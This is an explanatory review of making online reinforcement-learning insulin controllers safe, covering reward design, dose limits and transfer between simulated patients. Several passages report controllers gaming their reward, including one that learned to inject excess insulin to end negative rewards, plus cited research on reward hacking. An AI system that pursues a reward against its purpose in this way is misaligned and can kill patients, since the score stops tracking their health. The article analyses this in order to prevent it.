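# Making online reinforcement learning safe for insulin dosing: population transfer, PID guidance, dual-hormone pumps and the limits of simulators

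## How insulin is dosed automatically, and what a learning controller would change

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients must take it for life. Many now wear a system that partly automates dosing. A sensor estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. In commercial systems, engineers wrote the dosing rules or the underlying models in advance. Researchers have also built controllers that learn how to dose from the results of their own doses, a method called online reinforcement learning. At first, such a controller can't predict well what a dose will do, and an insulin overdose can kill. The three main measures for making early learning safer are starting from a dosing policy learned on other patients, letting a conventional controller guide the first phase, and adding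 glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Almost all the evidence on these measures comes from simulated patients.

### Low glucose, high glucose and the clinical targets

Clinicians call glucose below 70 mg/dL hypoglycemia and glucose above 180 mg/dL hyperglycemia. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, which can end in coma or death within hours, while too little causes hyperglycemia, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, mostly over years. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, one group of patients averaged roughly 154 mg/dL and the other roughly 212. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024) reports that the first group had 50 to 76% less onset and progression of these long-term complications.

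There is good reason to lower a patient's glucose, but lowering it brings the patient closer to hypoglycemia, which does harm faster than high glucose. *Artificial Intelligence for Blood Glucose Level Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes* names hypoglycemia as the main obstacle to keeping glucose normal.

The clinical targets reflect this asymmetry. For most adults, the committee recommends spending more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dL (the "time in range"), less than 4% below 70, and less than 1% below 54. Over a day, that is about 17 hours or more in range, less than an hour below 70 and less than 15 minutes below 54. For older adults, the committee lowers the time-in-range target to 50% and the limit on time below 70 to 1%. *Diabetes technology (Update 2026)*, a German-language guideline, keeps the 70% target. Because these targets are averages, a controller could meet them all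 over a year and still kill its user in a single night.

### The sensor, the pump and the delay between them

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) measures glucose in the fluid between cells just under the skin. Glucose there lags behind blood glucose, and the lag matters most when glucose is changing quickly, such as after a meal or during exercise. The readings are also noisy.

The pump infuses rapid-acting insulin in two patterns. Basal insulin is the steady background supply the body needs even without food. A bolus is a larger single dose, given for a meal or to correct a high glucose reading. A healthy pancreas responds to a meal almost at once. Insulin from a pump starts to act after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, as Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*. It keeps working for some hours after that and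 can't be removed once infused.

A controller therefore needs an estimate of "insulin on board", the insulin from past doses that the body has not yet used up. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) uses a simple estimate in which each dose counts in full at delivery and falls in a straight line to zero over four hours. The true curve is not straight, but the approximation is good enough to show how doses overlap.

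### One meal, worked through

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, write down the calculation that people with type 1 diabetes make at meals. It needs two personal numbers. The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. The bolus is then

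$$\text{bolus} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{carbohydrate ratio}} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}}$$

Fox and colleagues divide 500 by a patient's total daily insulin to get the carbohydrate ratio, and 1,800 by the same total to get the correction factor. Their virtual adult 1 uses 50.42 units a day, which gives a ratio of 9.92 g per unit and a correction factor of 35.70 mg/dL per unit. If this adult is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate with glucose at 200 mg/dL, and we assume a target of 144 mg/dL, the meal needs 60 / 9.92 = 6.05 units and the correction needs (200 − 144) / 35.70 = 1.57 units, for a bolus of 7.6 units.

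Misjudging a meal by a slice or two of bread can bring this adult to the edge of hypoglycemia. If the meal contains 40 g of carbohydrate but is estimated at 60 g, the bolus is two units too large. Those two units lower glucose by an extra 72 mg/dL, which sends it toward 72 mg/dL.

Poor timing can do as much harm. An hour after the bolus, 5.7 of the 7.6 units have yet to act, by the straight-line estimate. If the sensor reads 250 mg/dL at that moment, the correction term alone comes to another 3 units. Giving them would add a second dose before most of the first has taken effect. Fox and colleagues guard against this by leaving out the correction term whenever the patient has eaten in the past three hours.

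Insulin needs also differ greatly between people. For the same meal at the same glucose, virtual child 1, who uses 17.47 units a day, needs 2.6 units. The adult's bolus would be almost three times that dose.

### PID control and model predictive control

Automated insulin delivery hands some of this arithmetic to an algorithm. The first system to win approval, the MiniMed 670G in September 2016, used a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, as *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* recounts. A PID controller is a fixed rule that sets the dose from the present glucose error, the accumulated sum of past errors and the rate of change:

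$$a_t = k_P\,(b_t - b_g) + k_I \sum_{j=0}^{t} (b_j - b_g) + k_D\,(b_t - b_{t-1})$$

Here $a_t$ is the dose for the current step, $b_t$ the latest sensor reading and $b_g$ the target. The three constants $k_P$, $k_I$ and $k_D$, called gains, fix the weight of each term. With positive gains, high or rising glucose increases the dose. (Papers on glucose control use different sign conventions, so a gain from one paper may not fit the formula in another.)

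With illustrative proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.002, 0.0001 and 0.01 units per mg/dL, suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL, the target is 144, the reading five minutes ago was 190, and past errors sum to 500. The three terms come to 0.112, 0.050 and 0.100, so the pump delivers 0.26 units over the next five minutes. If the previous reading had been 210, the derivative term would have been −0.100 and the dose would have dropped to 0.06 units.

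The PID formula has no term for food, so the controller can respond to a meal only after glucose has started to climb, and by then the insulin is late. The sum of past errors can also stay large after glucose has started to fall, and keep insulin flowing when it should stop. Commercial PID systems add "insulin feedback", a term that reduces the dose when a lot of insulin is already active.

Instead of applying a rule, model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose under different sequences of doses, and picks the sequence with the best forecast. The controller delivers only the first dose of that sequence and repeats the calculation at the next reading. It can hold insulin back while glucose is still at 200 mg/dL if the model predicts that earlier doses will bring it down. MPC depends on the model being accurate. When a patient's sensitivity to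 insulin drifts from the value in the model, the forecasts become wrong, and so do the doses.

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a randomized crossover trial in which personalized MPC kept patients in range 74.4% of the time, compared with 63.7% for PID. Five hours after an unannounced 65 g meal, average glucose was 181 mg/dL under MPC and 220 mg/dL under PID. Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly.

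One might expect MPC to have swept PID from the market. It has taken most of it. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, list four commercial MPC systems and one that uses PID, along with a system based on fuzzy logic, which encodes clinicians' rules of thumb. Royston, Hovorka and Boughton (2025), in *Closed-loop therapy*, collected results from everyday use of the five:

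| System | Controller | Time in range | Time below range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | MPC | 73% | 2.3% |
| DBLG1 | MPC | 72% | 0.9% |
| Control-IQ | MPC | 74% | about 1% |
| Omnipod 5 (adults) | MPC | 66% | 0.9% |
| MiniMed 780G | PID with insulin feedback | 72% | 2% |

The table can't be used to rank the devices, because the systems were tested on different users and some figures are means while others are medians. But the PID system does not stand out as the worst. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 28 randomized trials that ranks the MiniMed 780G first for time in range. Galeano and colleagues caution that such rankings rest on indirect comparisons, since no randomized trial has compared the commercial systems directly. A system's details, including its safety limits and settings, probably matter at least as much as the type of algorithm it uses.

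This is a demanding baseline for a learning controller, because four of the five systems already meet the 70% target in daily life and all five stay well below the 4% limit.

All five systems are hybrid, so the user still has to announce each meal and usually count its carbohydrate. The iLet, a sixth system, needs only a rough meal size. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, identifies this reliance on meal and exercise announcements as the main gap between current devices and full automation, for which a new consensus framework now sets the criteria. Conventional engineering is closing the gap too. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first human trial of Vivera, MiniMed's next algorithm, in 24 adults over three phases of three weeks each. HCPLive's *MiniMed Vivera Algorithm* (2026) reports that participants in this small, short trial kept their time in range above 70% even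 without announcing meals.

### What a learning controller does differently

Some commercial systems already adapt to their users. The CamAPS FX algorithm re-estimates the user's insulin sensitivity over time and revises the infusion every 8 to 12 minutes, according to *Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro*. But engineers decided which quantities the algorithm adjusts and how each one affects the dose. A reinforcement learning controller learns the entire rule for setting a dose from recent readings.

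The method has its own vocabulary, which Tejedor, Woldaregay and Godtliebsen, in *Reinforcement Learning Application in Diabetes Blood Glucose Control*, apply to diabetes. The controller is the agent and the patient's body is the environment. The state is the information on which the controller bases a choice. In the work of Fox and colleagues it consists of the past four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses at five-minute steps, 48 of each. The action is the next dose. The reward is a number that follows each action and is higher when glucose is safer. The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into a dose, and the aim of learning is a policy that earns the largest expected total of rewards:

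$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Fox and colleagues set it to 0.99 per five-minute step, so glucose an hour from now carries 89% of the weight of glucose now, and glucose four hours from now carries 62%. A much smaller factor would give almost no weight to glucose in the hours when a dose acts.

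The value function supplies the link between a dose and its late effects. It estimates the total future reward from a given state, and a close relative, written $Q(s,a)$, does so for a given dose in that state:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state that comes next. In the first minutes after a bolus the reward carries almost no information about whether the bolus was right, because the insulin has not begun to act. The learner starts with a poor guess at $Q$. After each step it compares that guess with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state, and moves the guess a little toward the sum. Over many repetitions the penalty for a low at three o'clock works its way back to the excessive dose at one.

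Tejedor and colleagues see this tolerance of delay as a strong argument for reinforcement learning. They add that it does not need a model of how glucose and insulin interact. This is an advantage over MPC when MPC's model is wrong, but it also causes the safety problem, because a learner without a model has to find out what a dose does by giving it.

Fox and colleagues compared a learned controller with a tuned PID controller in simulation, without announcing meals to either. The learned controller delivered most of its post-meal insulin within an hour, while PID took more than 90 minutes. They then gave virtual adult 1 identical meals every day and made the mealtimes steadily more regular. A clinical risk score that weighs low glucose more heavily than high fell by about 24% under the learned controller and 12% under PID. Few real people eat on such a regular schedule, so these reductions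 would probably be smaller in practice.

### What the sensor leaves out

Glucose control is partially observable, meaning that sensor readings don't capture everything relevant to what happens next. The hidden part includes food in the gut, insulin still under the skin and the sensor's own error. Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the state contains all of this information. For example, two people's sensors may both read 120 mg/dL when one has just finished lunch and needs insulin soon, while the other took a bolus an hour ago, skipped the meal and needs sugar.

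The usual remedy is to give the controller some history. Fox and colleagues supply the full four hours. Emerson and colleagues summarize the same span with nine glucose values half an hour apart, plus running estimates of active insulin and unabsorbed carbohydrate.

A history of sensor readings and insulin doses only partly makes up for what a controller cannot observe. Fox and colleagues measured the remaining gap by training one controller on the simulator's complete internal state, 13 variables that no device could read in a person. Its median risk score was 3.58 (lower is better), compared with 6.50 for the controller that had only the history. A third version, which received standard meal boluses from announced meals and learned the rest, scored 4.24. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from not knowing about meals, which is also why it is so hard to free users from announcing them.

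### Why learning on a patient is dangerous

A reinforcement learning controller can learn online or offline. In online learning, it chooses doses, observes the results and updates its policy as it goes, in a patient or a simulator. In offline learning, it works from a fixed record of doses that someone or something else chose, such as months of data from a PID pump. Offline learning exposes nobody to a half-trained controller, but the record shows the results only of doses that patients actually received, so a policy that chooses different doses relies on guesses about their effects.

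Research on online reinforcement learning for insulin dosing has taken place almost entirely in simulators, most often the UVA/Padova model. Its equations describe how glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and how insulin removes it. The common version has parameters for 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). Researchers add a meal schedule and sensor noise, connect a controller, and can simulate years of treatment without risk to anyone. The US regulator accepts the simulator in place of some animal trials, but the model leaves out much of ordinary life, such as exercise and illness.

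In a person, the same process would mean trying doses whose effects the controller has not yet learned. The controller has to try them, because if it only repeated familiar doses, it could not learn whether others are better. According to Emerson and colleagues, online learning is dangerous because the controller starts with little knowledge and because the learning itself is unstable, which can make a good policy worse.

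Based on the correction factors, three unneeded units of insulin without food would lower virtual adult 1's glucose from 144 mg/dL to about 37 mg/dL, and a single unit would lower virtual child 1's from the same level to about 41 mg/dL. These estimates are rough at such low glucose levels, but both are far below 54 mg/dL, and clinicians want patients to spend less than 1% of their time below that threshold. Stopping delivery once the sensor shows the fall is not enough, because the rest of the dose has yet to act and an insulin-only pump cannot counteract it.

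Fox and colleagues trained controllers from scratch in rounds of 20 simulated days and tested them as training went on. At every stage before the fiftieth round, or roughly the first 1,000 days, more than 17% of ten-day test runs ended in catastrophic failure, defined as glucose below 5 mg/dL. The rate in people would presumably be lower, because the virtual patients never ate to treat a low, as real people commonly do when someone is awake to notice it.

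## Choosing the reward and the range of doses

Before a learning controller gives its first dose, its designers choose the reward it will maximize and the range of doses it may give. A bad choice of either can lead the controller to learn harmful dosing, however good the learning algorithm is. Under one natural choice of reward, for example, a fatal overdose can score higher than keeping the patient alive.

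### Scoring glucose by risk

Time in range is the obvious candidate for a reward, since clinicians use it as a target, but it counts a reading of 65 mg/dL and a reading of 25 as equally bad. Fox and colleagues tried it, along with distance from a target, and got less hypoglycemia with the Magni risk function, which converts a glucose level $b$ in mg/dL into a risk score:

$$\text{risk}(b) = 10\,\left[3.5506\left((\ln b)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

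The reward at each five-minute step is the negative of this score. Risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises on both sides, much more steeply on the low side. It is about 56 at 50 mg/dL and about 18 at 250 mg/dL. At 70 mg/dL, $(\ln b)^{0.8353}$ is 3.348, which is 0.445 below 3.7932. Multiplying this difference by 3.5506 gives −1.58, whose square is 2.5, and multiplying that by 10 gives a risk of 25. At 280 mg/dL the same term is 4.238, or 0.445 above 3.7932, so the risk is again 25.

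The risk formula printed by Fox and colleagues has two errors that anyone rebuilding this controller would need to correct. The constant is given as 3.35506, and a misplaced bracket makes it multiply only the logarithmic term. As printed, the formula gives the lowest risk near 3 mg/dL, so a controller that minimized it would aim for a lethal glucose level. The mistake is probably only in the paper, because the paper also gives the risk as 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, which is true only of the correct formula, and its trained controllers kept glucose mostly in range. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022) repeats the wrong constant. With the bracket in the right place, that constant changes the risk only slightly, giving 22 instead of 25 at 70 mg/dL.

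How much worse a low is than a high is partly a matter of judgment, and risk functions differ on it. Viroonluecha and colleagues also describe the Clarke risk function, which has the same general form but other constants and a zero at 112.5 mg/dL. Calculating both functions at a few glucose levels shows how far apart they are:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Clarke risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
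| 70 | 7.8 | 25.0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| 400 | 57.0 | 56.3 |

A glucose level of 50 mg/dL is about as bad as 250 on the Clarke scale and as bad as 400 on the Magni scale. A controller trained on Magni risk is therefore penalized more for lows relative to highs, and will keep glucose higher to avoid them.

*Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives low glucose ten times the weight of high glucose in its reward for type 1 diabetes, and reverses the weights for type 2. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) uses several rewards to represent different patients' preferences, including a squared Magni risk. Squaring raises the penalty for a reading of 50 from about three times the penalty for 250 to about ten times.

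### Why a fatal overdose can score best

Since risk is never negative, a reward equal to minus the risk is never positive. Every further step of life can only lower the total. A training run ends when glucose leaves the limits set for the simulator, and after that the learner loses nothing more. Suppose risk stays at 25 for good. With Fox and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, survival is worth

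$$-25\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{-25}{1 - 0.99} = -2{,}500$$

while death is worth 0. The quickest way to end the run is a massive dose of insulin.

This comparison leaves out the reward lost while glucose falls. If glucose dropped steadily from 140 to 10 mg/dL over two hours, the discounted risk during the fall would total roughly 1,200. Death would still score higher than a lifetime at risk 25. But it would score lower than a lifetime at 6.5, the median risk that Fox and colleagues' trained controllers reached, because that lifetime is worth −650. The incentive to cause death is therefore strongest early in training, when the controller manages glucose poorly and its estimate of future reward is low.

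When Viroonluecha and colleagues used the negative of the Clarke risk as the reward, the controller learned to end the negative rewards by injecting more insulin.

Fox and colleagues countered the incentive with a penalty of −100,000 whenever glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL. In a test on six virtual patients, the penalty cut the share of runs ending in catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2% to 0.2%. In principle, the penalty is also large enough to make death score worse than any form of survival. The highest Magni risk inside the limits is about 400, at 10 mg/dL, and staying there forever would give a discounted total of about 40,000.

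But that margin depends on the discount factor. With the 0.999 that Viroonluecha and colleagues use, the same endless low would add up to a penalty of about 400,000, more than the termination penalty. They object to termination penalties because the size of the penalty is another setting to tune, and the right value depends on how long the runs are expected to last.

Their own first experiments compared two rewards on one child, one adolescent and one adult, with runs that ended as soon as glucose left the range from 70 to 350 mg/dL. One reward was the negative Clarke risk with a termination penalty, and the other gave one point for each step inside the limits. Under proximal policy optimization, a standard learning algorithm, the adult's runs lasted 64 minutes on average with the risk reward and 556 minutes with the simpler one, while the child's lasted 43 and 234 minutes. A second algorithm,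 soft actor-critic, did badly with both rewards. None of these controllers was fit for use, but the risk reward was clearly worse, even with its penalty.

For the adult, time in range would reverse the ranking of the two rewards, with 95% for the risk reward and 42% for the simple one. A run that ends as soon as glucose drops below 70 has spent nearly all of its short duration in range, so time in range means little unless the length of the runs is also known.

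Viroonluecha and colleagues gave their final controller 1 point for each step with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, zero outside that range, and −100 if glucose went below 10 or above 1,000. Because no step the patient survives scores below zero, the controller can never gain by letting the patient die. But 181 mg/dL and 11 mg/dL both earn zero, which is odd for a safety-critical task. The controller kept virtual patients in range about 73% of the time. That result can't be attributed to the reward alone, because the team also made the controller act less often, so that it could observe more of a dose's effect before choosing the next. They regard that change as the key one.

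Another solution is to add a constant to every reward. When Fox and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that had already learned on another patient, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to each reward. By the Magni formula, the reward is then positive at any glucose level between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, and a lifetime at a risk of 25 is worth +7,500. Adding a constant would not change which policy is best if all runs were the same length, but it matters here because a run can end early.

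Large penalties remain in use. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) sets a penalty of −15,000 for a predicted glucose level of 39 mg/dL or lower. This threshold seems more sensible than 10 mg/dL, since a person would be in serious danger long before their glucose fell to 10.

### How much small changes to the reward matter

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried four reward functions in turn on a controller that delivers both insulin and glucagon. All four pay the same amounts inside the target range and differ only in how they punish glucose outside it:

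| Glucose (mg/dL) | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 or above 300 | −10 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 30 to 70 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 rising to −0.5 | −1 rising to −0.6 |
| 70 to 90, 140 to 180 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 90 to 140 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 180 to 300 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 falling to −1 | −0.4 falling to −1 |
| **Time in range** | **75%** | **88%** | **86%** | **93%** |

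The spread of 18 percentage points is more than twice the gap between the best and worst commercial systems in everyday use. Functions 3 and 4 differ by no more than 0.1 at any glucose level, but their results are seven points apart.

Some of that gap may be luck. Zhu and colleagues give a single score for each function, measured on one virtual patient (the simulator's average adult) during the general phase of training. They do not report how much the score would vary if they repeated the training. They also do not give time below range for each function, so the function with the best score was not necessarily the safest. The comparison does support a warning about published results. If a team tries several rewards and reports the best, part of its advantage over a conventional controller may come from trying several and choosing the best.

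The biggest gain, 13 points, came when Zhu and colleagues made the harshest penalties milder to stabilize learning. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, needed a penalty of −100,000, though they too found that returns became more consistent once they removed it for fine-tuning. A huge penalty for rare events strongly discourages them, but it also makes the learner's estimates of future reward jump whenever one occurs.

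In *Optimizing Blood Glucose Control through Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Sarani Rad and Li trained the same learner on Magni risk and on a reward of their own. Their reward combines the squared distance from 125 mg/dL with a small penalty for insulin and a bonus for varied actions. Average risk was 4.96 with the Magni reward and 3.45 with theirs. But with both rewards, glucose was in range 87% of the time and below range 3% of the time, and average glucose was identical to two decimal places. Given so exact a match, the difference in risk is at least as likely to come from a reporting error as from milder extremes. The squared distance also penalizes 70 mg/dL as much as 180, so it loses the extra protection against lows that makes Magni risk attractive.

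Research on type 1 diabetes has no agreed standard for the reward, as *GUIDE* (2026) notes. The paper introduces a new one, which adds up the scores of the glucose values predicted for the next hour. This at least shortens the wait between a dose and its reward.

A reward can also go wrong by measuring something other than health. A learner may then score well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) studied reward hacking in four simulated tasks, one of which used Fox and colleagues' glucose simulator. Across the tasks, more capable learners often did better on the faulty reward and worse on the true one.

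Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same glucose task with a reward that puts the cost of treatment first. The resulting controller saves money but harms the patient's health. Their repair method has a judge choose the better run in each pair, where one run comes from the trained policy and the other from a safer reference policy. It uses these choices to learn a correction to the reward, then repeats the process.

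On the glucose task, this repair method beat every alternative Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, although the judge was a program with access to the true health score, and clinicians would be less consistent. When they trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, results eventually got worse. This is a particular concern for an online controller, which would keep optimizing for as long as the patient wore it.

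### Limiting the doses a learner can try

The range of available doses determines how much harm a single bad choice can do. The simulator's 30 virtual patients need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day, so a range that suits an adult is dangerous for a child.

Suppose a controller gave virtual child 1 the 7.6 units of insulin that virtual adult 1 needs for a 60 g meal at a glucose of 200 mg/dL. That is about 5 units too many for the child. Each unit lowers this child's glucose by 103.02 mg/dL, so the excess could in principle lower it by about 500 mg/dL, far more than the starting level of 200. To survive, the child would need roughly another 140 g of carbohydrate to offset the excess, at 28.62 g per unit.

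Smaller errors scale in the same way. If the controller can give every patient between zero and 7.6 units, an error of a tenth of that range shifts the adult's glucose by 27 mg/dL and the child's by 78 mg/dL.

Fox and colleagues set the maximum dose separately for each patient, at 43.2 times the patient's basal rate. They chose this multiplier so that the controller can give at most roughly one normal meal bolus in five minutes. On four difficult patients, removing this scaling raised the median risk by 13%, from 9.92 to 11.23.

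The design also makes it easy for the controller to give no insulin, since the right dose between meals is usually tiny or zero. The network's output lies between −1 and 1. A positive output sets the dose as a fraction of the patient's maximum, and any negative output means no insulin. A network that had to output exactly zero would often be slightly off. With this range, even an untrained network whose outputs scatter around zero gives no insulin about half the time.

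When Fox and colleagues shifted the output range to remove negative values, the catastrophic failure rate on virtual child 1 rose from 0% to 6.6%. They chose this one patient arbitrarily, so the size of the effect may differ in others. The increase makes sense because, after the shift, a middling output delivers a substantial dose every five minutes.

In contrast, Viroonluecha and colleagues allowed doses from 0 to 30 units for every patient. The maximum is more than eleven times the meal bolus of virtual child 1. They noticed that high doses quickly caused hypoglycemia in some of the children, and the wide range probably contributed to the very short runs in their first experiments.

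Zhu and colleagues chose the most cautious range of doses. A standard calculator sets the meal boluses, and the learner can only suspend the basal rate, halve it, keep it, or raise it to 1.5 or 2 times its normal level. If basal insulin makes up 30% of virtual adult 1's daily total, an hour at the double rate adds about 0.6 units and lowers glucose by about 22 mg/dL. A mistake of that size leaves time to correct it. But the restricted doses also leave the controller unable to handle unannounced meals, which was the main thing Fox and colleagues wanted a learned controller to do.

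Designers can also discourage needless doses through the reward. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts 0.005 points for each bolus and another 0.005 per unit, with a further penalty for a bolus given while more than 3.5 units are still active. A fixed threshold again ignores differences in how strongly patients respond to insulin, since 3.5 active units would lower virtual adult 1's glucose by 125 mg/dL and virtual child 1's by 360 mg/dL.

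Scaling doses to the patient also means that a network trained on one patient can give doses of roughly the right size to another. An output of 0.5 means about half of that patient's meal bolus, whether the patient is an adult or a child.

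## Starting from a policy learned on other patients

Transfer learning can skip most of the dangerous early phase of online learning. Researchers train a policy on one or more patients, copy it to a new patient and then fine-tune it, which means it keeps learning from the new patient's data. Fox and colleagues tested this on the simulator's 30 virtual patients and compared it with training a policy from scratch for each patient. The copied policies were far safer in the early months, but they were safest before any fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning is meant to adapt the policy to the patient.

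### What Fox and colleagues copy

Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, has two parts. The actor is a neural network that holds the policy. For each state it outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and during training the controller draws its dose at random from that curve. The critic estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward of a dose, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the actor to make doses with high estimates more likely. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the quantity that the algorithm maximizes:

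$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the policy spreads its choices over more doses, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this entropy bonus. The bonus keeps the controller trying different doses, which in a person would mean deliberately varying their insulin. When Fox and colleagues test a controller, they switch off the randomness and give the mean dose.

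They had first tried an algorithm that picks from a fixed list of doses, but this was impractical because a list that covers a whole day's needs includes doses that are dangerous at the wrong time.

The networks process the four-hour history in five-minute steps, using two recurrent layers that carry memory from each step to the next. They receive no meal announcements.

Fox and colleagues fully trained a controller on one child, one adolescent and one adult, then copied its actor and critic to the other patients in the same age group. The source patients appear to be child 1, adolescent 4 and adult 1, whom they also used to tune the algorithm's settings. They fine-tuned each copy for 50 rounds of 20 simulated days, compared with 300 rounds for controllers trained from scratch. Each starting policy comes from a single patient, although later papers sometimes describe it as a policy for the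 general population. Adult 1 uses 50 units of insulin a day, and the adults who receive the copy use between 34 and 68.

### How well the copies do

Fox and colleagues tested each method in 9,000 runs of ten days. Catastrophic failure again means glucose below 5 mg/dL, and the other figures are medians:

| | PID | Learned from scratch | Copied and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 8.86 | 6.50 | 6.83 |
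| Time in range | 71.7% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.98% | 0.73% | 1.04% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 24.7% | 26.2% | 26.6% |
| Catastrophic failures | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.22% |

Both learned controllers have lower risk than PID, mainly because they cause less hypoglycemia, although patients spend slightly more time with high glucose than they do under PID. PID's average rank of 2.97 out of 3 means that it had the worst median risk in 29 of the 30 patients.

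Transfer kept most of this advantage, but it had the highest failure rate of the three. There were 20 failures with transfer, about 11 with PID and about six from scratch. These counts are small, so the gap between 20 and 11 could be chance. The gap between 20 and six is less likely to be chance, but failures tend to cluster in a few difficult patients, so the 9,000 runs are not independent trials.

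Fox and colleagues also tried keeping only the best of three training attempts for each patient. This cut the failure rate to 0.13% for transferred policies and to zero for policies trained from scratch. A real patient would have to go through all three attempts, without the fresh start that a simulator allows each time.

In one patient, Adolescent 2, transfer prevented a failure that occurred when the controller learned from scratch. This patient can go ten days without insulin and stay below 1,000 mg/dL, the level that triggers the termination penalty. The controller trained from scratch learned that it could reliably avoid the penalty by giving no insulin, and it stopped experimenting. The patient spent 97% of the time above 180 mg/dL. A copied policy already gives reasonable amounts of insulin, so it did not get stuck giving none, and time above 180 mg/dL dropped to 39.2%.

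The other advantage is speed. With no data from the new patient, the copied policy had a lower risk than PID in just over 40% of runs, which is respectable given that Fox and colleagues had tuned the PID controller separately for every patient. Still, its median risk was 10.31, worse than PID's 8.86. After ten rounds, or about 200 days, its median risk had fallen to 7.95 and it was beating PID in 59.6% of runs. A controller that starts from scratch needs far longer to reach that level.

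### Why fine-tuning can add danger

Before fine-tuning, none of the test runs with copied policies ended in catastrophic failure. After five rounds of fine-tuning on the patient, or 100 days, 0.5% did, and the rate fell to 0.22% by the end of training. The rate was over 17% early in learning from scratch, so transfer avoided nearly all of these early failures.

Fox and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may produce overly aggressive dosing. A plausible reason is that a competent policy seldom drives glucose very low, so the new patient's record contains few examples of the effects of an overdose. If this patient needs more insulin than the source patient did, larger doses mostly earn higher rewards in the early data, which contain little evidence of how large a dose is too large.

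The change of reward for fine-tuning may contribute as well. Under the original reward, with its termination penalty, death scored about 99,000 points below a lifetime at a risk of 6.5. With the penalty gone and 100 added to each reward, the same lifetime is worth

$$\frac{100 - 6.5}{1 - 0.99} = 9{,}350$$

and death is worth 0. The cost of killing the patient falls to less than a tenth of what it was, just as the controller meets a patient it has no experience of. The copied critic also starts out with estimates about 10,000 points too low for ordinary states, and it is unlikely to correct them all at the same pace. While it does so, the small differences that separate a good dose from a slightly excessive one could get lost. Fox and colleagues consider the penalty unnecessary at this stage because the copied policies are already stable. Fine-tuning with and without it, and counting the failures,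 would show whether they are right.

Their selection procedure did not prevent the increase. After every round they run the current policy for ten more simulated days and discard it if glucose leaves the range from 30 to 1,000 mg/dL. At the end they keep the version with the lowest risk. The 0.5% is the failure rate of policies that had passed this check, which can miss a failure that occurs only once in 200 runs.

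The 0.5% also excludes the fine-tuning period, because it is measured in test runs where the policy no longer changes and always gives its mean dose. During the 100 days of learning before testing, the controller draws doses at random around the mean, and a real patient would receive them.

### Matching the source to the patient

If part of the danger comes from a mismatch between the two patients, choosing the source patient more carefully should help. Basu, Kondrup and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose the source patient by insulin response. They also transfer, rather than a policy, a neural network that forecasts the source patient's glucose.

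To measure insulin response, they set a virtual patient's glucose to 100 mg/dL with no food or insulin in the body, give the smallest dose on the controller's list (about 0.23 units for an adult), and time how long glucose takes to rise to 120. The index is

$$\kappa = \frac{120 - 100}{\text{dose} \times \text{time}}$$

If one adult takes 90 minutes and another takes 180, their indices are 0.97 and 0.48. The second adult counts as more sensitive, because the same dose holds glucose down for longer. Patients with similar indices form a group. All the children except child 8 fall into one group, and the adolescents split into two. The text describes two groups of adults, but a figure caption describes three.

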